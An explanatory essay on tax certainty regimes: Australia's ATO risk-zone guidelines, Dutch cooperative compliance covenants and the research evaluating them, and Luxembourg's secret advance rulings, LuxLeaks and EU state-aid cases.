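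The condition would be harder to apply to a company that takes two steps some months apart. Suppose it reorganises a subsidiary in March, mainly for tax reasons, and sells it in November. If a buyer turned up unexpectedly in October, the reorganisation stood alone and the list would cover it, but if the directors had planned the sale since February, the two steps probably belong together. The dates are the same either way, so somebody would have to read the directors' emails to find out what they intended. The list would settle whether a reorganisation is acceptable, but the company would still need to show why it reorganised when it did.

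The statute provides only that a "transaction" includes a series of transactions. Miller & Chevalier complained in 2010 that nobody knew how a court would divide up a deal with several parts. The question was easy in LGI's case because LGI completed the steps in four days and admitted that they depended on each other. Future taxpayers will presumably take longer and admit less, which would make the question harder.

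Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* reports that business groups supporting LGI's request for a rehearing argued that the ruling lets the IRS challenge routine deals that comply with the code. Tyler Martinez, who directs litigation for one of those groups, said the IRS would probably use the doctrine more aggressively, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026). Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) advises companies to define the scope of a transaction carefully. Companies can do that when they plan a deal, but the IRS may define the scope differently in an audit, and it will not tell them beforehand how.

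## Australia's published risk zones

American companies have to guess which deals the IRS will challenge, but the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) publishes much of the equivalent information in documents called practical compliance guidelines. These often sort common arrangements into risk zones without deciding whether they are lawful.

### What a guideline protects

The ATO set out the idea in 2016 in PCG 2016/1, which covers its practical compliance guidelines in general. Hall & Wilcox's *Play it safe with the ATO* quotes the guideline's main metaphor, that taxpayers can "swim between the flags" by choosing arrangements the ATO calls low risk. Lifeguards on Australian beaches use flags to mark the safest water. The approach also lets the ATO direct its staff to riskier areas, according to the ATO's *Practical compliance guidelines*.

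A guideline protects a taxpayer less than a ruling does. Suppose a company pays $100,000 too little tax because it relied on the binding part of an ATO ruling that turns out to be wrong (all dollars in this section are Australian). It does not have to pay the shortfall. If it had relied on a guideline instead, it would owe the $100,000, according to the ATO's *How our advice and guidance protects you*. The ATO would not add interest or the usual penalties, as long as the company had acted reasonably and in good faith.

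In practice the company might never get the bill. If the ATO changes its view, it will not reopen earlier years for someone who relied on a guideline in good faith, according to The Tax Institute's *Allocation of professional practice profits*. This makes a guideline firmer than HMRC's low-risk view, which HMRC can withdraw at any time. A guideline is also free to use and requires no application. But the ATO is only promising how it will use its own staff, and if a dispute reached court, the judge would decide it on the statute.

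### Six colours for offshore hubs

Suppose a mining company sells ore to Asian customers through a related company in Singapore. The more commission the Singapore company keeps, the less profit Australia can tax. Australian law requires related companies to deal on terms that unrelated companies would accept, but honest experts can disagree about what unrelated companies would charge. In PCG 2017/1, the ATO (2017) sorted such "hubs" into six risk zones.

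A hub is in the white zone if its pricing is already settled, for example because the ATO has agreed to it in advance or a court has ruled on it in the last two years. The owner doesn't have to rate it unless something important has changed. A hub is green, or low risk, if its results are at or below the ATO's published benchmark for that type of hub. For a green hub, the ATO will usually check only that the figures are right and that the hub has economic substance, such as its own employees, and the owner can keep simpler records.

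Above the benchmark, the zones are blue (low to moderate risk), yellow (moderate to high), amber (high) and red (very high). The colour depends first on how much tax is at stake and then on the owner's records. Poor records move a blue hub to yellow and a yellow or amber one to red. Owners in all four zones must send the ATO extra information every year, and the ATO reviews the riskiest hubs first. An owner who can't apply the benchmark and does nothing about it is rated red, but can lower the rating to amber by providing adequate documents. Any owner can try to reach the white zone by negotiating a pricing agreement with the ATO.

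The ATO may also ask large companies to report their colour, although this is far less than the continuous disclosure in Dutch cooperative compliance.

The ATO stressed that it does not presume a hub outside the green zone has the wrong prices. The guideline is also not a safe harbour. A hub in the green zone may have the wrong prices, and the owner must still work out what the law requires.

The ATO also foresaw that companies might treat the benchmark as an allowance. Suppose a hub earns $4 million a year and could earn $6 million without leaving the green zone. If its owner raised the hub's commission to close that gap, Australia would lose $600,000 in tax at 30 per cent. The ATO warned owners not to do this and said it would watch for a "drift" up to the benchmark. So it could treat two hubs with the same profit differently if one had recently raised its prices to reach that level.

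### Scoring a lawyer's profits

Lawyers, accountants and other professionals can often save tax by sending part of their firm's profits to a spouse, a family trust or a company. If they go too far, the ATO can use Part IVA, Australia's GAAR. PCG 2021/4 includes a scoring table they can use to judge how likely the ATO is to investigate.

Taxpayers must pass two gateways before they can use the risk zones. The first is that the arrangement has a sound commercial rationale. The warning signs in the ATO's *Assessing the risk* include needless complexity, a gap between legal form and substance, and a tax result at odds with the commercial one. HMRC looks for similar signs under the British GAAR. The second gateway is that the arrangement has no high-risk features, such as shares that carry a discretionary right to dividends, or payments to entities that have tax losses. If an arrangement fails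 either gateway, the ATO may consider using Part IVA.

A professional who passes both then adds up three scores.

| Score | Share of profit on own tax return | Tax paid on the whole profit | Own pay compared with the market rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 90% | Over 40% | Over 200% |
| 2 | Over 75%, up to 90% | Over 35%, up to 40% | Over 150%, up to 200% |
| 3 | Over 60%, up to 75% | 30% to 35% | Over 100%, up to 150% |
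| 4 | 50% to 60% | Over 25%, under 30% | Over 90%, up to 100% |
| 5 | Over 25%, under 50% | Over 20%, up to 25% | Over 70%, up to 90% |
| 6 | 25% or less | 20% or less | 70% or less |

A total of 10 or less is green, 11 or 12 is amber, and 13 or more is red. Anyone who reports the whole profit personally is green automatically.

One of the ATO's examples concerns Julie, who runs a legal practice with three other people through a company. Her share of the profit is $800,000. She takes $380,000 as salary, and her family trust receives the other $420,000 as a dividend. The trust pays $50,000 to her husband, Kurt, and $370,000 to a second company, which Julie owns. At 2020–21 rates, Julie, Kurt and the second company pay a total of $244,584 in tax. Julie would have paid about $331,000 if she had received all the money herself, so the arrangement saves about $86,000, at least until the second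 company pays the money out.

Julie reports 47.5 per cent of the profit herself, which scores 5. The tax comes to 30.6 per cent, which scores 3. Her salary is 117 per cent of the $325,000 that the industry pays for similar work, which also scores 3. Her total of 11 puts her in the amber zone, where the ATO is likely to look more closely.

Now suppose she takes another $20,000 as salary and her company gets $20,000 less. She then reports exactly half the profit, so her first score falls to 4 and the others stay the same. Her total is 10, which puts her in the green zone. The change costs her $3,800 in tax, and she still saves about $82,000.

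Julie could also end up in the red zone without changing anything. If a better survey showed that the market rate for her work was $425,000, her original salary would be 89 per cent of it, and her total score would be 13. But the ATO lets people leave out the third score if they can't practically find an accurate benchmark. They are then green with 7 or less, amber with 8 and red with 9 or more. Without the third score Julie would have 8 and be amber again, so a professional who finds an unfavourable benchmark has some incentive to conclude that no accurate one is available.

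### The guideline the ATO withdrew

The ATO had issued guidelines on the same subject in June 2015. It withdrew them in December 2017, saying that people were misinterpreting them and applying them to arrangements beyond their scope. Finlaysons' *ATO releases draft Practical Compliance Guideline PCG 2021/D2* (2021) describes the withdrawal as sudden.

Numerical tests make it easier to follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Suppose a guideline's only condition were that professionals report half their profits themselves. An adviser could have a client report exactly half and send the rest to a company that would pay no tax on it because of past losses. The client would meet the condition, but the ATO is unlikely to have intended to allow this arrangement.

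The gateways are a sensible answer. The adviser's client would fail the second one, however good his score, because his money goes to a company with losses. The first gateway catches schemes that the ATO has not thought to list, so it supplements the scoring table much as a GAAR supplements detailed tax rules.

For the same reason, it brings back some of the uncertainty that the table was meant to remove. Julie can calculate her score in an afternoon, but she has to judge for herself whether her arrangement is commercial enough, and the ATO can ask for evidence on both gateways even if she is in the green zone. Pitcher Partners' *ATO releases long awaited new guidelines for professional firms* says the guideline provides no safe harbour from Part IVA. So Julie is not much better off on the question of purpose than Martin is with HMRC's worked examples. The second gateway probably helps her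 more than the first, since she can check whether her firm has the listed features.

The ATO treated people who had relied on the old guidelines fairly well. If their arrangements were commercial and had no high-risk features, they could keep using the guidelines until June 2022, or until June 2024 if the new scoring gave them a worse rating. Tiger Global got no such grace period when the Indian circular it had relied on lost its force. But the ATO's new guidelines did not take effect until July 2022, so a lawyer who became a partner in 2018 had no guideline in force for about four years.

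### Paying to stay green

Julie's obligations under Australian law are the same whether she reports 50 per cent of her profit or 47.5 per cent. But suppose she thinks that staying in the amber zone gives her a one in four chance of an audit, which would cost her $20,000 in advisers' fees. The expected cost is $5,000, more than the $3,800 in extra tax, so she is better off paying the tax even if she is certain that she doesn't owe it.

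If most lawyers reason this way, 50 per cent becomes the rule in practice, although Parliament never enacted it. Hall & Wilcox report that some practitioners are offended that the ATO might be using "lore" in place of law. The courts may never get to correct the 50 per cent rule, because taxpayers who have moved into the green zone have nothing to dispute.

A similar complaint followed a 2025 guideline on people who earn income from their personal services. Accountants Daily's *‘Nothing new’* (2025) quotes a commentator named Greco as saying that nobody had been willing to air their private affairs in court to test the ATO's view. The ATO promised not to spend resources pursuing people under Part IVA if they genuinely tried to move to a low-risk arrangement by 30 June 2027. This is generous, but it gives people who think the ATO is wrong another reason not to challenge it. The ATO made a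 comparable offer to the owners of offshore hubs. For a year, it would cancel penalties for those who disclosed their last four years and brought their prices into the green zone. The ATO plainly hoped to change prices as well as choose which ones to audit.

Even taxpayers in the green zone may find it expensive to prove that they belong there. The Tax Institute objected that a draft guideline on loans between related companies placed excessive burdens on low-risk taxpayers, according to Accounting Times' *Tax Institute raises concerns about ATO’s transfer pricing compliance approach*.

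The ATO's reply is that some questions have no precise answer. In *Speech to Tax Institute Financial Services conference*, Hirschhorn (2026), who runs the ATO's compliance work, argued that legislators can't anticipate every situation and that the tax acts are already too long. Hirschhorn thought that a ruling that the answer depends on the facts was not much use, and that people would be better off knowing what triggers the ATO's "risk flags".

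This is a good reply to anyone who wants the ATO to keep its ratings secret. The ATO has to choose whom to audit somehow, and if it chose in secret, Julie would run the same risk without being able to avoid it by paying $3,800. But secret ratings would not have pushed her towards 50 per cent. Publishing a threshold gives the ATO's opinion more influence over what people do, so it matters more whether that opinion is right.

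It is hard to tell how much the guidelines have improved compliance. Hirschhorn reported that large companies met about 91 per cent of their tax obligations around 2014, and that they now meet about 94 per cent when they file, or 96 per cent after the ATO has checked. But in those years the ATO also set up a well-funded taskforce against tax avoidance, and public anger at corporate avoidance was growing, so the guidelines may have contributed only a little.

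### Software payments after PepsiCo

An Australian business that pays a foreign company for software may have to withhold tax if the payment is a royalty. In a 2024 draft ruling, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) interpreted "royalty" broadly. After many objections, it released a draft guideline in August 2025 on payments it considered low risk. The ATO's *Low-risk payments relating to software arrangements* (2025) says the aim was to be clear about which arrangements "won't attract our attention".

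RSM (2025), an accounting firm, found this helpful, but noted that the draft ruling was broad enough to catch some arrangements the ATO now called low risk. Some businesses could therefore have owed tax that the ATO said it would not pursue, under the ATO's reading of the law. The Tax Institute thought that reading was wrong. It also wanted the guideline to cover more than the low-risk cases.

On 13 August the High Court ruled against the ATO in a case about PepsiCo's distribution arrangements in Australia. By four votes to three, the judges held that the payments were for drink concentrate and were not royalties, according to International Tax Review's *Landmark win for PepsiCo on Australian royalty withholding tax and DPT*. Bloomberg Law's *Australia Mulls PepsiCo Decision’s Impact on Software Guidance* (2025) reported that by September the ATO was considering what the ruling meant for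 software.

A year later, on 4 September 2026, the ATO replaced the August draft guideline with a longer draft, PCG 2026/D4, and issued its final ruling. The ATO's *Software royalties* (2026) invited comments on the new draft until 2 October. The final ruling takes into account the PepsiCo judgment, which the ATO lost, but largely keeps the ATO's core positions from 2024, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Same game, new rules* (2026).

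The new draft has five zones and no blue zone. PwC's *ATO finalises its software royalty ruling* (2026) sets out the tests. Suppose an Australian subsidiary pays its foreign parent $10 million a year for software to resell, and the parent spends $4 million on making and distributing what it sells to the subsidiary. The ATO subtracts those costs and a 5 per cent markup on them, which leaves $5.8 million. If the subsidiary treats at least 75 per cent of that, or $4.35 million, as a royalty and withholds tax on it, the arrangement falls in the green zone. At the 10 per cent rate in many tax treaties, the tax on $4.35 million is $435,000.

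If the subsidiary recognises no royalty and its customers need a password to use the software, it will usually be amber, unless its profit margin is high enough for yellow. A subsidiary that doesn't rate itself will also be amber. PwC add that the ATO may investigate a company that rewrites its contracts to reduce the tax, whatever its zone.

Seven of the draft's nine worked examples are green, one is amber and one is red. None is yellow, so like HMRC's Panel opinions, the examples help least with the middling cases. PwC consider the amber example the closest to an ordinary reseller. The company in it has no right to copy the software, but its customers pay by subscription.

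The ATO has also used the guideline to answer complaints about the ruling. One complaint was that the ATO had refused to bring back the idea of "simple use" of software from an older ruling on end users. The ATO (2026) replied that the idea was not relevant to the legal question, and that it proposed to treat end users' payments as low risk if they fell within the green zone. This should reassure most end users. But if the ruling is too broad, it would be better to correct the ruling, since the ATO can redraw the green zone without changing the law.

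The ATO has tried to get a public court decision on this issue. Oracle, the American software company, is disputing whether its Australian payments to an Irish affiliate are royalties, and it asked for the case to be paused while the Australian and Irish governments negotiated under their tax treaty. The ATO opposed the pause, but an appeal court granted it in October 2025. PwC does not expect an authoritative answer soon. Meanwhile, the subsidiary in the example can either withhold $435,000 a year that it may not owe, or keep the money and expect an audit.

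## The Dutch experiment in cooperative compliance

The Dutch system for large companies relies on regular conversation with the tax authority, whereas an Australian company can work out its risk zone without speaking to anyone at the tax office. Since 2005 the Dutch tax authority has signed agreements, called covenants, under which companies raise doubtful tax positions early in return for quick answers and less auditing. The Dutch call this form of cooperative compliance "horizontal monitoring", to distinguish it from traditional "vertical" monitoring, in which officials check returns afterwards.

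The minister responsible for tax brought the idea to parliament in June 2004, after an uproar over an agreement between the authority and residents of a mobile home park in Maastricht. The agreement covered how the authority would assess the residents' profits, and it turned out to be against the law. The minister's letter to parliament discussed stricter enforcement, but also proposed a lighter approach for taxpayers who met their obligations. Large companies had also been complaining that the authority distrusted them, and that its long audits found little because the companies already had thorough checks of their own.

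The scheme began as a pilot with 20 very large companies, according to *Tax supervision* (Stevens, Pheijffer and colleagues, 2012), the report of a committee that the government appointed to evaluate it. By early 2012 the tax authority had covenants with 177 of the 1,370 very large businesses it considered eligible, and with 954 of about 10,100 medium-sized ones.

### What each side promises

Under the standard covenant, the company must have controls and audits designed to produce a tax return free of material errors. It must tell the authority as soon as possible about any position on which the two might disagree, and answer questions quickly and completely. The authority must discuss the position, give its view as soon as possible with the company's deadlines in mind, and settle the return promptly. Unlike the French system, the covenant sets no time limit.

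The company's controls are called a tax control framework. A framework might require the finance department to report every large loan to the tax manager, or require someone to test the VAT codes on a sample of invoices each month. The authority at first refused to publish minimum requirements, and its staff had trouble deciding when a framework was good enough. A company could sign before finishing its framework, as long as it was working on one.

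### One doubtful loan

Suppose a Dutch engineering company wants to borrow €200 million from another company in its group. Like the British battery company, it can deduct the interest only if it has an acceptable reason for the loan. The company thinks its reason is good enough, but an inspector might disagree.

The finance department reports the loan to the tax manager, as the framework requires. She contacts the authority's account team before the company files its return, and preferably before it signs the loan. She sends the draft agreement and the board papers, explains why the company is borrowing from its own group, and gives her view of the law. The team may consult one of the authority's specialist groups. Some companies told the Stevens committee that these groups caused delays and paid too little attention to individual circumstances, though most were happy with how quickly they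 got answers.

If the authority agrees, the company deducts the interest, and the final assessment should match the return. If it disagrees, the company can give up the deduction or claim it anyway and let a court decide. The finance minister told parliament in 2010 that such a dispute would not end a covenant if the company had been fully open. But a covenant would lose its basis if a company used aggressive tax structures without fully disclosing them.

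The minister also expected companies with covenants not to keep testing the limits of the law. This is a real sacrifice, because Dutch courts let taxpayers choose the cheapest lawful route. In return, a company can get the tax authority's view on the purpose of a loan, which Britain's new clearance service refuses to give. The purpose of a loan falls under the company's duty to raise doubtful positions, which covers anything the two sides might dispute.

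### Assurance without a ruling

On the loan itself, the company gets something much like an advance ruling. The covenant differs from a ruling mainly in its effect on everything the company did not ask about. A company that sends out 300,000 invoices a year can't ask for a ruling on each one, but if the authority trusts the company's controls, it will check fewer of them.

The unchecked invoices may still be wrong. Both sides keep all their rights and duties under tax law, so if the company has used the wrong VAT rate on 4,000 invoices, it still owes the tax. The assurance is closer to an Australian green zone than to a ruling, because the authority is saying where it will look.

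Leiden Law Blog's *Promotion of tax compliance* explains that horizontal monitoring has no specific basis in tax law, and that the covenant can count as a private agreement. If the tax authority refuses a company a covenant, the company can't appeal, because Dutch tax law allows appeals only against the decisions it lists, and this refusal isn't one of them.

### The Stevens committee's findings

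The committee held round-table discussions, read 55 responses to an internet consultation and asked the authority for its figures. It also surveyed more than 3,500 tax officials, of whom over 60 per cent replied.

In the authority's own 2011 survey, 84 per cent of very large businesses and 76 per cent of medium-sized ones viewed the scheme favourably, and almost none viewed it unfavourably. Participants also seem to have filed on time more often, since the authority had to estimate the tax of fewer than 2 per cent of them, against 4 per cent of other businesses. They were about twice as good at paying on time, and about 5 per cent lodged objections, against 7 per cent of the others.

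But the authority had not measured compliance before it began, and it had no control group. Several people told the committee that the authority had started with companies that were already compliant. Picking the most punctual companies and doing nothing else would have produced similar figures. The committee therefore described the authority as "navigating without a clear compass" and concluded that it could not tell whether the scheme worked.

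It also found no evidence that the scheme saved officials' time. In 2011 officials spent 51 per cent of the hours they worked on very large businesses on horizontal monitoring, although only 42 per cent of those businesses had a covenant or were discussing one. Some of the extra time probably went into setting up the scheme. But the authority could not say how much time it had saved on companies whose controls it trusted, or even how it supervised them differently. It had planned to rely on the work of those companies' outside auditors but hardly ever did.

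Many companies also seemed to lose interest halfway. Once they had a regular contact and could discuss problems in advance, they had little reason to spend money on better controls. By the end of 2011 the authority knew how well tax controls worked in practice at only 18 per cent of very large businesses and 4 per cent of medium-sized ones.

### What the audits found

*The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance* (Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues, 2022) had much better data. The tax authority selected 274 of the roughly 7,000 largest Dutch businesses, sent them questionnaires, and then audited their VAT and corporate tax returns in depth, whether or not they looked suspicious. The final sample had 169 businesses, 47 of them with covenants. Auditors corrected the corporate tax returns of 59 per cent and the VAT returns of 57 per cent.

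Covenants were not significantly linked to the number or size of corrections. Siglé and colleagues suggest that other variables in their model, such as openness and good controls, may already capture the covenant's effect because they tend to go with having one. However, the unadjusted correlations between covenants and corrections were not significant either. With only 47 covenants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

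Businesses with a good working relationship with the authority had fewer and smaller corporate tax corrections, but not fewer or smaller VAT corrections. The corporate tax result looks fragile, because the simple correlation between the relationship and the size of the corrections was only −0.05. A clear link appears only after the model accounts for other factors, including how fairly businesses felt the authority treated them. Businesses that felt fairly treated had larger corrections, other things being equal, and Siglé and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

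The finding on controls is more convincing. Businesses with better controls had fewer corrections in both taxes, although the amounts were not significantly smaller. This makes sense if controls mostly catch slips, such as a wrong VAT code, while the large corrections come from managers' deliberate decisions. The study also raises the possibility that good controls help a company hide what it did on purpose.

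Siglé's doctoral dissertation had been more positive. It concluded that such programmes increase certainty and reduce aggressive tax practices, according to Nyenrode's *Cooperative compliance programmes increases tax certainty businesses* (2019). The audits give little support to the second claim, at least for the covenant itself.

### Who joins

*Cooperative compliance programmes* (Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues, 2021) compared participants with non-participants, using 394 survey responses from 2014 to 2018. About one in six of the 8,500 eligible organisations had joined. Larger organisations were more likely to join, but otherwise the two groups were similar kinds of organisation. Participants were more open with the tax authority, had better controls and felt more certain of their tax position. They also said they had a greater need for certainty.

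Participants should be expected to have better controls, since the authority uses openness and controls to decide whom to admit. Some companies also choose not to take part. Goslinga and colleagues cite earlier research which found that multinationals tend to stay out if they come from countries, such as the United States, where companies and tax officials are used to an adversarial relationship.

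Organisations that had been in the programme longer had worse controls, which selection doesn't easily explain. They may have relaxed once they were in, or the early ones may have joined when standards were lower.

The self-selection is only partly a fault. If careful companies volunteer, the authority learns which ones it can leave alone and can send its auditors elsewhere. But this works only if the programme takes less time than the audits it replaces, and the Stevens committee could not establish that it did.

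Nearly all of this evidence comes from people connected with the tax authority. Three of the four people who wrote the audit study worked there, as did all four who wrote the study of who joins. One of them, Lisette van der Hel, had also sat on the five-member Stevens committee. They deserve some credit for publishing results that did not make the programme look good, but it would be good to have a study by people outside the tax authority.

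### American and international versions

The American Compliance Assurance Process has a similar aim, with a company and the IRS trying to settle doubtful points before the company files its return. Companies with assets of more than $10 million can join, whereas Italy's cooperative programme began with a revenue threshold of €10 billion. Goslinga and colleagues cite Beck and Lisowsky's 2014 research as evidence that companies join such programmes because they need certainty. They also cite a finding that the American programme, much like the Dutch one, puts heavy demands on staff at the tax authority.

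A Dutch covenant covers only Dutch taxes, so it can't stop another country from taxing the same profit. The International Compliance Assurance Programme, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, deals with part of this problem. Several tax authorities review a multinational's cross-border pricing together, and each tells the company whether it considers the risk low. These assessments are more like HMRC's low-risk view than a ruling, but the company gets them from several countries at once.

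### Changes since 2020

The Dutch authority has since become more specific about what it wants. It published new guidelines on supervising large businesses in September 2021 and examples of good tax controls that December. PwC's *Dutch Tax Authorities updates ‘Good Practices TCF’* calls the examples a long-awaited answer to practical questions about designing a framework. The authority updated the examples in 2023, and its June 2025 guide puts more weight on strong frameworks and on companies' ability to assess themselves, according to PwC's *Tax administration*.

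Companies now have to do more of the checking. Meijburg's *Horizontal Monitoring Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* warns clients that the authority expects them to carry out their own audits and share the results. This should save officials time, but it moves some of the cost to companies and relies on them to report what they find.

The authority also treats the 100 largest businesses differently. According to *Horizontal monitoring/ Cooperative compliance*, Verouden's presentation on the authority's current practice, it approaches each of them, scores its openness and controls, and shows it an individual supervision plan. Other large businesses can apply for a covenant if they meet the entry criteria. A covenant lasts three years, and the authority evaluates the company before renewing it.

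These are sensible changes. Scoring all of the top 100 lets the authority also learn about companies that don't volunteer, and a three-year limit gives companies outside the top 100 a reason to keep their controls in order.

### What small businesses get

In 2012 the authority had the equivalent of 717 full-time staff for 2,562 very large organisations, or one for every three or four. It had 5,889 for about 1.5 million small businesses, or one for every 255. The very large organisations' more complicated tax affairs, and the fact that they accounted for more than half of the state's tax and contribution revenue, partly justify the difference.

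A small business joins through an accountant or tax adviser who has a covenant, since it can't have its own, and the authority relies on the adviser's quality checks. By the end of 2011, 33,462 small businesses had joined this way. A business whose adviser had no covenant might have to switch advisers, and some advisers complained that their clients faced more inspections than before, because the authority was still testing the system. In the authority's first sample of these clients' returns, 38 out of 45 were acceptable. This was a better rate than for other small businesses, but the sample was too small to prove much.

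The Stevens committee had serious doubts about how the authority had extended the scheme to small businesses. In July 2012 Van Vliet, a member of parliament, proposed a motion asking the government to define which taxpayers the scheme suited (*Motie van het lid Van Vliet*, 2012). An association of senior finance officials later said the scheme was the wrong approach for small businesses. The government disagreed in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, saying that for small businesses the relationship of trust was with the adviser.

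Martin would not get a covenant in the Netherlands either, but he might not need one. Verouden notes that any taxpayer can ask the tax authority in advance for its view of an uncertain issue. Martin would have to explain his situation to a stranger, though, whereas a large company has an account team that already knows its business.

### Officials who get too close

An account team may deal with the same company for years. The authority's own guide warned staff about the "risk of attachment", meaning they might lose the ability to judge the company objectively. The Stevens committee found no visible policy to prevent this, and suggested rotating staff, reviewing files or separating duties.

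The committee's most worrying evidence concerned old disputes, which the company and the tax authority normally tried to resolve before signing a covenant. Some people, including groups within the authority, said that it was prepared to "incur a loss" on past years to get a company to sign. The committee found no solid evidence of favouritism, but could not rule it out without examining individual cases, which required an exemption from tax secrecy and which it considered outside its task.

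Suppose an inspector and a company are arguing over €8 million in tax, and the inspector thinks each side has an even chance in court. Settling for €4 million is reasonable. If she accepts €2 million because her managers want another covenant, the company has received a gift of about €2 million. Competitors and members of parliament can't see either settlement, so they can't tell the reasonable one from the gift.

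## Luxembourg and Ireland: secret rulings and state aid

Outsiders can't see how a Dutch inspector settles with a company, and for years they couldn't see Luxembourg's advance rulings either. In the LuxLeaks disclosures of November 2014, journalists published hundreds of them. The rulings were legal in Luxembourg, and its tax office stood by them. But the European Commission had begun to argue that a tax ruling could be an illegal subsidy. It eventually made Ireland collect about €13 billion from Apple, although Irish officials had approved the company's tax calculations in advance.

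### What the leak showed

*Luxembourg Leaks*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), reported that the accounting firm PwC had obtained at least 548 rulings between 2002 and 2010. They covered more than 340 companies, including Pepsi, IKEA and Deutsche Bank. According to The Irish Times' *Exposed*, the total number of Luxembourg rulings was presumably much higher, because the files left out those obtained by other accounting firms.

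PwC drafted the requests, describing the companies, loans and payments a client was planning and explaining how it thought Luxembourg should tax each of them. The requests went to Marius Kohl, the official nicknamed "Monsieur Ruling". If he agreed, he sent back a stamped and signed confirmation, sometimes the same day. HMRC, by comparison, aims for 90 days on a large project. An official who answers the same day has to accept most of the adviser's facts and reasoning without checking them.

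Many of the letters concerned loans between companies in the same group. In a simplified example with invented figures, an American company owns a Luxembourg company, which lends €200 million at 5 per cent to a German company in the group. The German company deducts the €10 million it pays in interest each year, which saves about €3 million in German tax.

The Luxembourg company would normally owe €2.9 million in tax on that interest, at a rate of 29 per cent. But it raised the €200 million by issuing its American parent an instrument that Luxembourg treats as a loan and the United States treats as shares. It deducts €9.9 million a year as interest and pays €29,000 in tax on the remaining €100,000. The American parent reports no interest, because under American law it owns shares that have not yet paid a dividend. The group therefore pays 0.29 per cent tax on the €10 million. ICIJ found that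 some real companies had paid less than 1 per cent on the profits they moved into Luxembourg.

Without a ruling, a Luxembourg official might have decided years later that the instrument was really shares, or that €100,000 was too small a profit for a company that lends €200 million. The ruling removed that risk. German or American officials could still have objected, but they didn't know about the ruling.

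*The State Administration of International Tax Avoidance* (2017), a study of the leaked rulings, puts Luxembourg's corporate tax rate at about 29 per cent, higher than in most industrialised countries, and notes that the country also had rules against avoidance. Its tax-haven features came from the way officials applied these laws in secret, rather than from the laws themselves.

### The whistleblowers

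Luxembourg prosecuted two former PwC employees, Antoine Deltour and Raphaël Halet, and Édouard Perrin, a French journalist who had reported on the documents in 2012. The courts acquitted Perrin and eventually accepted that Deltour was a whistleblower, but they fined Halet €1,000. He had disclosed 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. The Luxembourg judges thought these added too little to the public debate to justify the harm to PwC.

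The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in February 2023, by twelve votes to five, according to *EIT:n suuri jaosto* (2023), a notice from the Finnish bar association (Asianajajaliitto). In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the majority held that the conviction violated Halet's freedom of expression. It found that the Luxembourg courts had taken too narrow a view of the public interest and had considered only the harm to his employer. The majority also considered the harm to PwC's clients, the data theft and the breach of professional secrecy, and still decided that the public interest outweighed them.

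The judgment helps employees who leak such documents, but it doesn't give anyone the right to see a ruling. A government that wanted the public to check its rulings would do better to publish them than to rely on leaks from people who risk prosecution.

### Law for one taxpayer

An official who gives a ruling is supposed to apply the law without changing it. If nobody else can read the ruling, it is hard to tell whether the official did that.

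Suppose two furniture chains both lend €200 million to their German shops through Luxembourg. The first has a ruling, in a private letter, that it need pay tax on only 1 per cent of the interest it receives, so it pays €29,000 a year. The second has no ruling and must rely on the same statute alone. Its adviser thinks 10 per cent would be safer, so it pays €290,000.

If the authority had published the letter, the second chain could have asked for the same treatment, and a member of parliament could have objected that 1 per cent was too low. While the letter stays secret, a court is unlikely to correct it, because the only two parties who know about it are happy with it.

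Some advisers probably knew more about the secret rulings than others. PwC had seen hundreds of these letters, so it had a good idea of what Kohl would accept. A company with a small local adviser did not have that advantage.

Lederman (2024) identifies three reasons so many large companies went to Luxembourg: an amenable tax administration, trust in the government, and secrecy. The number of rulings plummeted once these changed. Trust in the government is much of what an honest taxpayer seeks from any ruling, but the fall in numbers doesn't show how many companies would have come for that alone.

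### Did the companies pay less tax?

Huesecken and Overesch (2019), in *Tax Avoidance through Advance Tax Rulings*, compared companies named in the leak with companies not known to have rulings. After obtaining a Luxembourg ruling, the named companies had lower worldwide effective tax rates than the others, meaning that they paid a smaller share of their total profit in tax.

Companies that seek rulings may differ from other companies in size, profits or foreign business. Huesecken and Overesch therefore also used propensity-score matching, which compares each company that had a ruling with others whose characteristics made them about as likely to get one. If, hypothetically, a company with a ruling paid 24 per cent and its match paid 27 per cent, the estimated difference for that pair would be three percentage points. The matched comparison supported the earlier result.

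Matching can't control for differences that don't appear in the data, though. A finance director who asks PwC for a Luxembourg structure may also be cutting tax in several other countries, and the company's lower worldwide rate would reflect all of these cuts. The study also likely errs in the other direction, because some comparison companies may have had rulings through other accounting firms, which would make the measured difference too small. The study is good evidence that companies with these rulings paid less tax, but weaker evidence of how much the rulings contributed.

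Another study of the leak, *Tax Planning through Advanced Tax Rulings*, found no significant link between rulings and tax risk. But companies that had to disclose their "unrecognized tax benefits", which are tax savings they had claimed but treated as doubtful in their accounts, reported more of them after requesting a ruling. The study suggests that a ruling may increase uncertainty in countries it does not cover. In the example, the group would be sure of its €29,000 bill in Luxembourg but less sure of its €3 million saving in Germany.

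### How a tax ruling becomes a subsidy

EU countries set their own corporate taxes, but they may not use them to give state aid, meaning public support that favours particular businesses and distorts competition. A government that wants to give aid must notify the Commission and wait for approval. If it gives aid without approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money with interest.

A tax ruling counts as aid only if, among other things, it gives a company a selective advantage. To decide whether it does, judges first identify the country's normal tax system, then ask whether the ruling departs from it by treating comparable companies differently, and finally ask whether the logic of that system justifies the difference. Suppose a country normally taxes a company's whole profit at 25 per cent, and a ruling lets one company with a profit of €10 million pay tax on only €4 million.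 The company saves €1.5 million, and this is aid if nothing in the tax system justifies it. A ruling that applies the normal law correctly gives no advantage, even if the company pays little tax.

Most of the argument has been about the first stage. The Commission lost three well-known cases against Luxembourg and then won a much larger one against Ireland.

| Company | What the rulings accepted | Commission's estimate of the benefit | Result |
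|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat | A low taxable profit for a company that lent money to the rest of the group | €20–30 million | Commission lost, November 2022 |
| Amazon | Large payments for intellectual property from a taxed company to an untaxed one | About €250 million | Commission lost, December 2023 |
| Engie | Profits that one company deducted and another received tax-free | About €120 million | Commission lost, December 2023 |
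| Apple | Small profits for Irish branches, with the rest assigned to head offices elsewhere | About €13 billion | Commission won, September 2024 |

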